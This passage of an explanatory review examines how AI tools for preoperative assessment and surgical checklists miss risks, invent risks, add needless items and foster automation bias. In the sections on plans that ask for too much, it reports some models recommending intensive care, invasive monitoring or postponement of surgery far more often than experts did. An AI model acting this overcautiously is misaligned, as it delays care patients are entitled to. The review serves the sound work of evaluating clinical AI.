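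The hospital's protocol covered the drug with the instruction "SGLT2 inhibitors (eg. dapagliflozin): To stop for 3 days". An anesthetist would take dapagliflozin as one example of the class, but PEACH did not apply the instruction to the related drug. The one-day figure probably came from another part of the guidance or from the model's training.

The team changed the words in brackets to "dapagliflozin, empagliflozin and all other drugs in the same family" and asked the question three more times. All three answers were now correct and mentioned the risk of ketoacidosis with normal blood sugar. The old wording would have covered the invented patient, but it might not have covered her if her doctor had switched her from dapagliflozin to empagliflozin a month before surgery.

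The hospital could correct the line as soon as someone noticed the fault, without retraining a model. But someone noticed it because one of the patients happened to take the drug and a clinician already knew the answer. Any other line in the protocols that names one example of a class could cause the same error.

PEACH also missed risks in two other cases, where a reassuring recent statement seems to have outweighed an older warning. One patient had seen a cardiologist for heart symptoms but had dropped out of follow-up and now reported coping well with exertion. Another took three blood pressure drugs and had gone to the emergency department with dangerously high pressure in 2021 and 2024, but was now described as "well". For each patient, PEACH recommended only a telephone assessment in one run out of three. This kind of error is serious because it also removes the examination at which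 a doctor might have found the problem.

General-purpose chatbots, which do not have the hospital's protocols, may do worse on drug timing. Willson, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, asked ChatGPT 5.3 and Gemini 3.1 when 25 fictional patients should stop and restart blood thinners around a spinal injection or nerve block. If the gap between drug and procedure is too short, the patient can bleed around the spinal cord and suffer permanent nerve damage. By the 2025 American guidelines, 20% of ChatGPT's answers and 12% of Gemini's gave dangerously short times, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 16% of ChatGPT's answers gave no specific time, which is less dangerous because the clinician can see the answer is missing. The guidelines vary the timing by drug, dose and kidney function, so these questions were probably harder than most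 put to PEACH.

### What the 97.9% means

The headline result for PEACH is an accuracy of 97.9%. It depends on the rewording, and the published counts do not all agree.

| Measure | Before rewording | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 240 | 232 (96.7%) | 235 (97.9%) |
| Questions answered correctly in all three runs, out of 80 | 75 (93.8%) | 76 (95.0%) |
| "Hallucinations" in the summary of results | 4 | 1 |
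| Wrong answers itemized as hallucinations | 8 | 5 (the 8 minus the 3 corrected) |

The itemized list matches the accuracy figures, since 240 minus the 8 listed items is 232. The lower hallucination counts match neither the list nor the accuracy figures. In one place, Ke and colleagues print 232 out of 240 beside 97.9%, but 232 out of 240 is 96.7%.

The whole improvement comes from three new answers to the question that had exposed the fault. This shows that the repair worked for this patient, but not that PEACH would do better with new patients. The researchers also report that the updated tool's accuracy of 97.9% is significantly better than 95%, with a *p*-value of 0.018. The same calculation with the original 232 correct answers gives about 0.15, which is not significant. Both calculations treat the 240 answers as independent, though they come from asking the same 80 questions three times.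 The updated tool was fully reliable on exactly 95% of the questions.

Ke and colleagues also use "hallucination" in an unusual way, for errors that could harm a patient, including advice that contradicts the guidelines. The word normally refers to something a model has made up. They call harmless errors "deviations" and count them as correct. In one deviation, PEACH's answer correctly ruled out a telephone assessment for a patient but omitted an X-ray showing narrowed disc spaces in the neck. The omission didn't affect that decision. In a checklist, the same finding might have prompted someone to test how far the patient could bend the neck, which affects how easily an anesthetist can place a breathing tube.

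Only 12 of the 80 questions asked how to manage a patient, which is the task closest to drafting a checklist. The empagliflozin question was one of them. Clinicians also chose what to ask, so the test could not reveal a danger that they overlooked and PEACH's answers omitted.

PEACH also wasn't tested on the sickest patients. Among the 69 questions with a full history, every patient was in physical status class 2 or 3. In the Zurich study, Borcard and colleagues found that the two best models gave exactly the same score as the experts for at least 98% of class 1 patients, but for only 34–56% of those in class 4, which means an illness that constantly threatens life. An exact match is a strict test, and the experts also agreed with each other less often on class 4 patients. Still, PEACH's accuracy is a poor guide to how it would perform on the sickest patients, for whom a missed risk is most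 likely to be fatal.

*An exploratory study of large language models in preoperative anesthesia assessment* (Ping, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok on 41 difficult patients, who had serious heart disease or similar risks and needed other surgery. The models calculated a standard heart-risk score correctly for 46%, 71% and 76% of the patients, respectively. They had no guidelines to work from, and the ChatGPT model was a smaller version, GPT-5 mini. Their plans leaned toward too much caution, yet none of the models recommended monitoring brain activity to judge the depth of anesthesia, which shows that a cautious tool can still leave things out.

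That test was easier than real work in one respect, because the models didn't have to find the important facts in the records. Anesthesiologists had already read each record, extracted those facts and written them up as a short case, which a colleague checked against the original. The test therefore excluded many of the misses that arise from gaps, free text and summaries.

### Cut-offs that are too high

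In the New Taipei study, GPT-4o also rated each patient's risk of nausea or vomiting after surgery as low, moderate or high. Of the 49 patients who had either within a day of surgery, it had rated 17 as high risk, five as moderate and 27 as low. Lowering the cut-off from high to moderate would have caught five more of these patients but still missed 27.

If a checklist showed an anti-nausea item only for patients at high risk, its sensitivity would be 35%. Showing it for patients at moderate risk as well would raise sensitivity to 45% but add six more false alarms. In the group of 10,000, the first policy would miss about 131 of the 200 people at risk, and the second would miss about 110.

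Even the lower cut-off misses more than half of the patients who became ill, because they were in the low-risk group. This is probably partly because the available records lacked facts that a nurse could have learned by asking. Not smoking raises the risk of nausea, but the records documented it for only 26 of the 600 patients, which cannot be the true number of non-smokers. They documented past motion sickness or nausea after surgery for only 20.

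Lin, Lu and colleagues also report that 94.5% of the patients whom GPT-4o did not rate as high risk had no nausea, only 2.7 percentage points above the 91.8% for all patients. Such a figure becomes less informative as the danger becomes rarer. In the group of 10,000, a tool that never flagged anybody would be correct for 98% of patients but miss all 200 at risk.

When a hospital sets the cut-off for a model that predicts a probability, it chooses how many at-risk patients the model will miss. Published research often gives hospitals too little information to make that choice. *Prediction of Complications and Prognostication in Perioperative Medicine* (Arina, Kaczorek and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 studies of models that predict death around surgery. In 19 of them, the researchers left out important measures of performance or reported a low sensitivity or a low positive predictive value.

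### Models trained on other patients

A cut-off also works only if predicted risks roughly match actual risks at the hospital using the tool. If a model trained elsewhere predicts an 8% risk for a patient whose true risk is 12%, a 10% cut-off will hide the warning. This can happen even when the model ranks patients correctly by risk.

In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*, Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict complications at a hospital they weren't trained on. They used data from 35,702 patients at three Japanese hospitals, training models on two hospitals and testing them on the third, with each hospital serving once as the test site. Within 30 days, 10.9% of patients had at least one of the serious complications the models were meant to predict.

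The models ranked patients by risk fairly well at a hospital that had contributed no training data. With only preoperative data, they had an AUROC of 0.78–0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has a complication gets a higher predicted risk than one who does not.

The probabilities were less dependable. Overall, the models tended to overestimate risk, which is more likely to cause needless warnings than misses. But at the hospital with the youngest patients, one model underestimated the danger for higher-risk patients. That model also used data from the operation and the hours after it, so it would not be used to choose preoperative items, but a preoperative model could make the same error.

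Moving to a different hospital worsened the models' predictions more than the passage of time did. Nishino and colleagues took the models that used data from the operation, trained them on patients from 2021 to 2023, and tested them on later patients at the same three hospitals. Predicted and actual risks matched closely. The researchers recommend that each hospital adjust the probabilities to its own patients before using such a model. Their test was also fairly easy, because all three hospitals belong to the same medical school and the study excluded emergencies and heart surgery.

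Arina and colleagues reviewed 103 tools, covering work up to August 2023, and found that few surgical models had been tested even that much. They judged 90% of the studies to be at high or unclear risk of bias, often because the researchers had too few complications for the number of predictors or did not explain how they chose their patients. A model with 85% sensitivity in such a study may be less sensitive at the next hospital, and the 30 misses would then become 40 or 60 with the same software.

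### Questions that disappear

Any of these failures can leave a question off an adaptive checklist that still looks complete, which also makes misses hard to count afterward. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, describes a tool that screened 6,193 surgical cases for patients who needed a medical team to share their care. Its sensitivity was 94%, which would mean 12 misses in the group of 200 rather than 30. But that figure comes from only the 17% of cases on which physicians gave feedback. The physicians' judgments served as the correct answers, and they may have known what the tool recommended when they made them. If a physician looked no further because the tool had not flagged a patient, a miss could be counted as a correct result or not counted at all.

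Removing a question because the record lacks an answer can also keep that answer missing. Suppose a tool removes the question about motion sickness when a patient's record does not mention it. Nobody asks her, so the record stays blank and she gets the same low risk rating before her next operation. Developers who later train a new model on those records will have no more information about motion sickness than before.

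Teams also skip questions on a fixed list. In the Copenhagen videos, they asked the airway question aloud in a third of operations. At that rate, teams using a fixed list would ask it for about 67 of the 200 patients with a difficult airway. An adaptive list with 85% sensitivity would show the question for 170 of them, and teams that still asked it only a third of the time would ask it for about 57. To match the fixed list, they would have to ask it for about 39% of the patients for whom it appeared. A shorter list might well produce that modest improvement. But this calculation relies on the 85% figure and treats all difficult airways alike. The 30 patients for whom the adaptive list omits the question are the ones whose records gave no warning, so their teams are also the least likely to be prepared.

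## How does it invent risks or add needless items?

Of the 10,000 surgical patients in the earlier example, 9,800 do not have the risk. The tool's specificity is the share of these patients it leaves unflagged. At a specificity of 90%, it wrongly flags 980 of them. It also flags 170 of the 200 patients who do have the risk, so only about 15% of its 1,150 warnings are right. This percentage is the tool's positive predictive value.

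These false warnings can occur even when the software and the record have no faults. Other invented risks come from mistakes, as when an LLM states something that is not in the record, an old chart error carries over into the checklist, or a guideline's mild suggestion becomes an instruction.

### Rare dangers and false warnings

If π is the share of patients who have the risk, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

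In the example, so many warnings are wrong mainly because π is only 0.02. If 2,000 of the 10,000 patients had the risk, the same tool would flag 1,700 correctly and 800 wrongly, so 68% of its warnings would be right. With only 200 patients at risk, specificity would have to reach about 98.3% for half the warnings to be right.

False items add up when a checklist has many conditional items. The figures below are for a patient with none of the risks, assuming the items are independent.

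| Conditional items the software considers | Average false items at 90% specificity | Chance of at least one | Average false items at 98% specificity | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 41% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 | 1 | 65% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 20 | 2 | 88% | 0.4 | 33% |

Items on a real checklist are not independent, because they draw on the same patient record. A patient with a long problem list may get four false items while a patient with a short one gets none. The average number of false items per patient stays the same, but they are concentrated on the lists of sicker patients, whose teams have the most to discuss.

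By this measure, a fixed checklist does worse. It includes the airway question for all 10,000 patients, and the answer is no for 98% of them. Nobody calls these needless questions false alarms, because they aren't claims about the patient. The team can answer "Is a difficult airway likely?" in a moment, but "Difficult airway predicted" may lead them to call a second anesthetist. The 980 false warnings therefore matter more if the software presents its items as findings.

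### Facts that are not in the record

LLMs sometimes state things that have no basis in their input. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from LLM-written clinical notes. They judged 1.47% of the sentences to be hallucinations, and 44% of those to be serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. If errors fell at random, a 30-sentence note would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one serious hallucination. The 1.47% rate is an average over 18 experimental set-ups, so a well-built tool could do better.

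Scout may be one such tool. It answers questions about a patient's record at Duke University's hospitals and links every claim to the note or test result behind it. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, cite an earlier trial in which reviewers checked 187 of Scout's claims and found none fabricated. That is encouraging, but this result is still compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 1.6%. Scout's task is also easier than drafting a checklist, because it does not diagnose or recommend treatment.

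An LLM can also copy the patient's details correctly but get the medical facts wrong. In *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations*, Andrei, Giet and colleagues (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions from anesthesia exams. The models classified 86–94% of the answer options correctly on average, but on 11–20% of the questions, depending on the model and the exam, they gave false or unsupported medical information although they had apparently understood the question. The examiners looked for hallucinations only where a model had lost marks, so they would have missed false explanations for correct answers. These rates come from 2025 models and exam questions, and don't show how often a model would invent a fact about a patient.

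A surgeon who judged an item added by a model by how well the model argued for it would often be misled. In *Diagnosing Hallucination Risk in AI Surgical Decision-Support*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had three surgeons score six models on 30 spine cases. In the second round, when the cases included scans and follow-up findings, scores for rationality reached 98.1%, but scores for the recommendations were 81.0%.

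### Errors already in the chart

Citing a note does not help if the note is wrong, as many are. *Lost in transcription*, a study of surgical ward rounds, found at least one wrongly documented plan for 11% of patients. Copying old text into new notes then preserves such errors. In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, every respondent agreed that copying can increase errors, and some admitted forgetting to update the copied text.

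A false entry in an allergy list can persist and trigger repeated warnings. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people at a Boston hospital about pop-up warnings. One clinician described patients whose records list an opioid allergy because the drug once made them itch, which is a side effect rather than an allergy. The warning returns with every opioid order. Another clinician described warnings about acetaminophen for patients who had taken it six times during their last hospital stay.

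A rule-based checklist would turn the false opioid allergy into an item about avoiding opioids, and the anesthetist might needlessly plan weaker pain relief. An LLM could in principle detect that the patient had since tolerated the drug, but it could also treat five copies of one mistaken sentence as five separate observations. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* cites tests in which leading LLMs accepted and elaborated on invented medical claims when the claims were written in confident clinical language.

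A summary can turn a true note into a false risk by dropping a qualifier. For example, "possible heart failure" becomes "heart failure", or a throat abscess that healed years ago is reported simply as a throat abscess. The San Diego summary tool's mistake about a narrowed heart valve may also have exaggerated a risk, since one reading of Kahl and colleagues' description is that the summary made the disease sound worse.

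### When "consider" becomes "should"

Guideline panels grade their recommendations as strong or weak. A strong recommendation is meant for nearly every patient it covers, while a weak one leaves room for the clinician's judgment and the patient's wishes. If software leaves out the grade, an optional step looks required.

Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, tested GPT-5 on 59 statements from four European guidelines on colorectal cancer and polyps. They wrote a short case for each statement and asked GPT-5 for the most appropriate management under current guidelines. Three experts then judged whether each answer agreed with the guideline and whether its wording matched the strength of the recommendation and of the evidence.

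| | Content agreed with the guideline | Wording matched its strength |
|---|---|---|
| Strong recommendations (44) | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| Weak recommendations (15) | 93.3% | 33.3% |
| All, general question | 91.5% | 74.6% |
| All, model told to weigh strength and evidence | 96.6% | 94.9% |

The model was as accurate on weak recommendations as on strong ones, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem. It usually erred by using a word such as "should" where the panel had been tentative. Only 15 recommendations were weak, and the experts knew the official grade when they judged the wording, which may have made them stricter.

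The last row suggests that the wording, at least, may be easy to fix. When Maida and colleagues added an instruction to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, 12 more answers passed. A hospital could add that instruction to its tool permanently. Checklists are harder to fix because their items are only a few words long. "Heart scan done?" is too short to convey the panel's doubts, so a checklist may have to leave off an optional scan or mark it as optional.

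### Longer lists

An LLM can also add too much to a checklist when it has no details about a specific patient. Caliskan, Basak, Erdem and Kudas had GPT-5 write 12 checklists for enhanced recovery after surgery, a set of measures that help patients recover faster, such as getting them out of bed early. The checklists covered weight-loss surgery and operations for stomach and bowel cancers. The study appeared in the *World Journal of Surgery* in 2026, and a blog post, *GPT-5 Made Better Surgery Checklists Than Humans*, summarizes the main results.

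Two surgeons and a clinical informatics specialist compared the 12 GPT-5 lists with 12 that people had compiled, without knowing which were which. According to the blog post, the GPT-5 lists covered 97% of the items in the guidelines and the human ones 89%. The GPT-5 lists also scored higher for clarity, at 4.8 against 4.2 out of 5. But they were longer, which the researchers called "bundle inflation", and poorly tailored to individual patients. For instance, the nutrition steps for someone having a sleeve gastrectomy should differ from those for a bowel cancer patient after six months of chemotherapy.

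Coverage rises when a list includes another guideline item but does not fall when the list includes something useless, so a list of every conceivable precaution would score 100%. It also does not measure whether teams complete the list or patients do better. Because Caliskan and colleagues had GPT-5 fit the lists to procedures, their result does not show whether the model can choose items for a particular patient. They advised treating the output as a draft master list, in which local staff separate the core items from the conditional ones.

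An LLM can leave out needed items as well as add unmatched ones. *Concordance Between Clinical Practice Recommendations Generated by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared the 103 recommendations in a Spanish enhanced-recovery guideline with those Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted from the same 617 articles the expert panel had used. The model produced three to eight recommendations per topic however many the panel had written, so it omitted much of what the experts included on the longer topics. Between 19% and 30% of its recommendations matched nothing in the guideline, though some of those may be sensible ideas that the panel rejected or overlooked. The steady number per topic suggests that the length of an LLM's list can depend more on the model than on how much there is to check.

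### Plans that ask for too much

When given real patients' details, models have tended to recommend heavy precautions. In Ping and colleagues' test of 41 heart patients, the expert panel recommended intensive care after surgery for nine. Grok recommended it for 30, ChatGPT for 35 and DeepSeek for 37. Even if DeepSeek's 37 included all nine, its positive predictive value would be only 24%, and it would have recommended intensive care for 28 of the other 32 patients. Three of the 34 patients who had surgery went to intensive care, although a shortage of beds kept that number down.

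The models also recommended more invasive monitoring than the experts thought necessary. All three recommended a pressure line in an artery for at least 83% of patients, and DeepSeek suggested an ultrasound probe in the gullet even for low-risk keyhole surgery. Part of the cause was that ChatGPT miscalculated the standard heart-risk score, often counting general risk factors, such as high blood pressure, that are not part of it. A tool with guidelines and hospital protocols, which these models lacked, might recommend less monitoring.

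A needless request for an intensive care bed can delay an operation if none is free. A tool can also recommend postponement directly. *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management* (Durmuş and Bulun Yediyıldız, 2026) tested four models on 100 invented cases of patients on blood thinners who were due for planned surgery. Claude Opus 4.5 advised going ahead in all 100 cases and GPT-5.4 in 97, but DeepSeek and Qwen did so in only 53 each. Nearly all the postponements were among the 48 cases that the researchers designed to have no straightforward answer.

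Two anesthesiologists rated the decisions without knowing which model had made them. They gave the lowest score to roughly a quarter or more of DeepSeek's and Qwen's decisions on whether to proceed, which suggests that many of the delays were unnecessary. Claude never recommended postponing surgery, which was probably wrong for some patients, since no model's decisions were approved in more than 84.5% of ratings.

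Needless tests are the best-documented harm, and hospitals order many of them even without AI. Mott, Greene and colleagues (2025) explain in *Right-Sizing Testing Before Elective Surgery for Patients With Low Risk* that routine blood tests and heart tracings before minor surgery do not improve outcomes for healthy patients, but can reveal harmless abnormalities that lead to more tests and delay the operation. Such testing and its consequences cost $18 billion a year, by one estimate.

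Mott and colleagues helped three Michigan hospitals cut testing before gallbladder, hernia and breast-lump surgery from 68.0% of patients to 40.3% within six months. The study had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. Staff had to work around outdated automated reminders to order tests, and some nurses kept ordering the tests from habit after the policy had changed. An adaptive checklist that adds a needless test could therefore lead staff to keep ordering it even after someone corrects the software.

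### When staff stop reading

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to any warnings after seeing many irrelevant ones. Most of the evidence comes from drug orders and hospital wards. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical center whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four per admission that mattered. The center withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts. The paper also cites research by Ancker and colleagues in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert when a patient's visit produced more of them.

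Clinicians override most drug alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* puts the rate above 90% in some hospitals and warns that overriding can become a habit, so that staff dismiss true alerts too. But an override rate does not measure alert fatigue, because an override may be the correct response to a duplicate or irrelevant message, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out. Dismissing an opioid warning for a patient who once itched, for example, is not a sign of inattention. Stronger evidence of harm comes from *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review that found staff sometimes ignored alarms or switched them off because there were so many.

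A surgical checklist has room for fewer needless items than a ward's alert system. Each one-minute pause covers so few items that a single false one may take up a tenth or more of the time. The whole team has stopped to listen, so if an item is plainly wrong for the patient, several people learn at once that the list can be wrong, and they may pay less attention to the next item.

### Is a false item worth the seconds it costs?

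Many hospitals accept false warnings because each one takes only seconds, while a missed danger can kill. Khan and Schnipper cite a health system where pop-up alerts appeared 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or roughly five seconds each. At that rate, the 980 false warnings in the example would take about 80 minutes in total over 10,000 operations, and 170 patients in real danger would get a warning. Leaving fatigue aside, the warnings are worthwhile if missing a patient is more than about six times as bad as a false warning, and missing a difficult airway is surely far worse than that.

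The argument is sound when someone can check the item immediately and safely. An anesthetist who sees a false airway warning can look into the patient's mouth and move on. The argument is much weaker when the item leads to a heart scan, an intensive care bed or a postponement, because surgery is then delayed by days, and the team often cannot tell that the warning was false until the test comes back. A false warning can also directly harm the patient if the clinician acts on it, for example by withholding a drug that the patient needs.

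It also assumes that people keep reading the warnings. Suppose the tool flags 170 of 200 at-risk patients and teams act on 80% of these true warnings, which protects 136 patients. The hospital then lowers the cut-off, so the tool flags 190 of the 200, along with many more patients who are safe. If the extra false warnings lead teams to act on less than about 72% of the true ones, the hospital protects fewer patients than before. Nobody knows how far this share would fall with an adaptive surgical checklist.

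The clinicians whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed wanted sensitive warnings for serious dangers and fewer warnings for everything else. The committees that approve alerts leaned toward the view, in one member's words, that "over alerting is better than under alerting". A committee that considers items one at a time can easily reach that view, since almost any single item seems worth five seconds. But each added item takes attention away from the others, which the committee is not considering at the time.

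## Why do clinicians follow wrong advice, and how often?

Suppose the 200 at-risk patients in the running example have difficult airways. The tool misses 30 of them, and an anesthetist working without it would miss 20 (10%). Together they should miss fewer than either would alone, but only if the anesthetist still examines the patients the tool has not flagged.

If she examines every patient, and her misses are independent of the tool's, she overlooks 10% of the 30 difficult airways the tool missed, so three patients reach the operating room with an unrecognized airway problem. If she examines only the flagged patients, all 30 do. That is ten more than she missed without the tool, even though the tool finds 85% of difficult airways.

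In general,

P(both miss) = P(tool misses) × P(clinician misses, given that the tool missed).

People who promise that a clinician will review every list are assuming that the last term equals her ordinary miss rate, here 10%. It can be much higher even if she ignores the tool. The patients the tool misses are often those whose records contain no warning, and an anesthetist who relies on the same records will also have trouble identifying them. Her 20 misses might include 12 of the 30 patients the tool missed and eight of the other 170, which would make the last term 40%. Deferring to the tool raises it further, because she has less reason to check the airway when the list has no airway question.

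| How the anesthetist works | Missed among the tool's 30 misses | Missed among the 170 flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| With the tool, checking everyone, misses unrelated to the tool's | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| With the tool, checking everyone from the same thin record | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| With the tool, checking only flagged patients | 30 | 0 | 30 |

A second check protects patients only to the extent that it is independent of the first. Even if she acts on every correct flag, as the table assumes, the tool does harm once she overlooks more than 20 of the 30 patients it missed.

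### Why people stop checking

People monitor automation badly when several tasks compete for their attention, a problem Parasuraman and Manzey call complacency in their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). At sign-in, an anesthetist may be preparing drugs and watching the monitor while the nurse reads out the list. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors near the end of a shift, when they have several things to do and the system has generally been reliable.

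People can also follow wrong advice when they aren't distracted. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed earlier experiments and found automation bias among people who had only one task, usually a diagnosis, when the output was hard to verify. Some checklist items are much harder to verify than others. An anesthetist can test an airway warning in seconds, but she might have to read years of notes to check a statement that the patient has no heart disease.

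The evidence on workload is mixed. *Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), lists workload, task complexity and time pressure among the conditions that affect how often people defer. But in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) deliberately varied the workload of 120 medical students prescribing for nine invented patients. Some cases had three drugs to enter and others had eight, and the students were interrupted during some of them. They followed wrong alerts about as often in every version. The test may have been too weak, because the longer cases were barely harder. Without alerts, students missed a dangerous prescription in 46% of the short cases and 48% of the long ones.

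Checking the advice does not always help, either. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues cite experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed to reject wrong advice and followed it anyway.

Trust also grows when the tool has been right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

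| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The figures do not show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed to these errors, because every radiologist saw them first.

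Some of this trust is reasonable. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with a working AI model in which the suggestion was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, about one in 44. In 477 readings, pathologists who had been wrong without the AI were right with it. A pathologist who rechecked every suggestion would check about 43 correct ones for each wrong one. As a tool becomes more reliable, each check is less likely to find an error, and clinicians get less practice at noticing mistakes.

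Fluent text may make clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice, but the evidence is indirect. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. The closest surgical evidence is an experiment by Leon and colleagues, described in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*. Surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery cases, then saw an expert's answer and could change their ratings. They withdrew approval in 7.57% of ratings and added it in 2.59%, so their first ratings were more often too generous than too harsh. The models scored 0.92 out of 1 for understanding the case but 0.51 for patient safety, a combination that could easily produce a convincing but dangerous plan. Leon and colleagues blame plausible but incorrect reasoning, but the experiment can't show that fluency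 was the cause because it didn't test the same errors in clumsy prose.

An explanation can have a similar effect. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a suggested diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, warns that a probability shown to two decimal places may look more certain than the underlying data justify.

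### Copying, anchoring and false information

Suppose a tool predicts that a patient will lose 900 ml of blood, and the surgeon would have estimated 300 ml without seeing the prediction. If she accepts 900 without thinking about it, that is automation bias. If she thinks about it but settles on 600, she has anchored on the tool's number, meaning she started from it and adjusted too little. If the tool also reports a clotting disorder that the patient does not have, she may reason carefully and still arrive at 900 because she is working from a false fact.

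A hospital would need different remedies for these causes. Asking the surgeon to make her own estimate first might reduce copying and anchoring, but it would do little to correct an error about the clotting disorder if she had no other source of information.

Researchers have tried to measure anchoring separately from automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimates on the screen. All of these estimates, including the wrong ones, came from a working model, which was highly accurate on about half the images.

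Rosbach and colleagues counted cases of automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumor cells, the minimum a sample needs for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 judgments made with the AI (7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of the threshold switched to the wrong side, matching the AI. In 29 judgments, the AI led an expert to switch from the wrong side to the correct one. Switches to the wrong side were therefore slightly more common, yet the experts' estimates became more accurate on average. Without a time limit, their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

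Some of the 38 experts' changes might have happened without the AI, because people who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number. No group repeated the task without the AI for comparison.

For anchoring, the researchers treated each final estimate *F* as a mixture of the expert's own first estimate *I* and the AI's estimate *A*:

*F* = (1 − *w*)*I* + *wA*.

The weight *w* is 0 if the expert ignores the AI and 1 if she copies it. In a statistical model, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own had a weight of 0.55. With *w* at 0.44, an expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%. If the true figure is 20%, she counts among the 38 because she crossed the 25% threshold, even though she didn't copy the AI. A measure of automation bias can therefore include anchoring too.

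Giving weight to the AI's estimate can be reasonable, because averaging two good, independent estimates is usually more accurate than relying on one. Rosbach and colleagues cite 50% as a sensible weight for such advice. But the experts also moved toward the AI's estimate when it was poor, although by a smaller amount.

The experts had only ten seconds for half of the judgments. They changed a right estimate to a wrong one 19 times in each half, but with the time limit those wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 in the other half. The experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight when time was short, 0.48 instead of 0.41. Operating teams are under similar pressure during a one-minute checklist pause.

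### Trained physicians and optional advice

Qazi and colleagues tested whether training and free choice protect physicians from a language model's mistakes in diagnosis (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, *NEJM AI*, 2026). The trial did not involve surgery. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

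Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. The recommendations were sound for half the physicians, but for the other half the researchers had planted significant errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

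Physicians offered sound advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the sound-advice group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. If the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three cases with planted errors, it lowered them by about 28 points in each. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial reports that about 70% of each group consulted the model, so the flawed-advice average includes physicians who never looked at the advice.

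The training clearly did not make these physicians immune. Whether it helped at all is unknown, because every participant had received it.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so the result may not be specific to automation. The trial cannot rule this out because it had no group that received the same errors from a colleague. It also had no group without advice, so it cannot separate the two effects that make up the 14-point difference. Wrong advice led some physicians away from the right answer, and others lacked the help that sound advice gave the comparison group. If physicians without AI would have scored 78%, for instance, the errors would account for about five of the 11.6 points between the two raw scores, and the missing help would account for the rest.

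A 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues bears on the objection. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), people wrote all the advice, but the researchers told clinicians that some of it came from an AI. Wrong advice made the clinicians significantly less accurate, and the label made no difference to their accuracy. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, because the clinicians did not especially trust a machine, at least in that setting.

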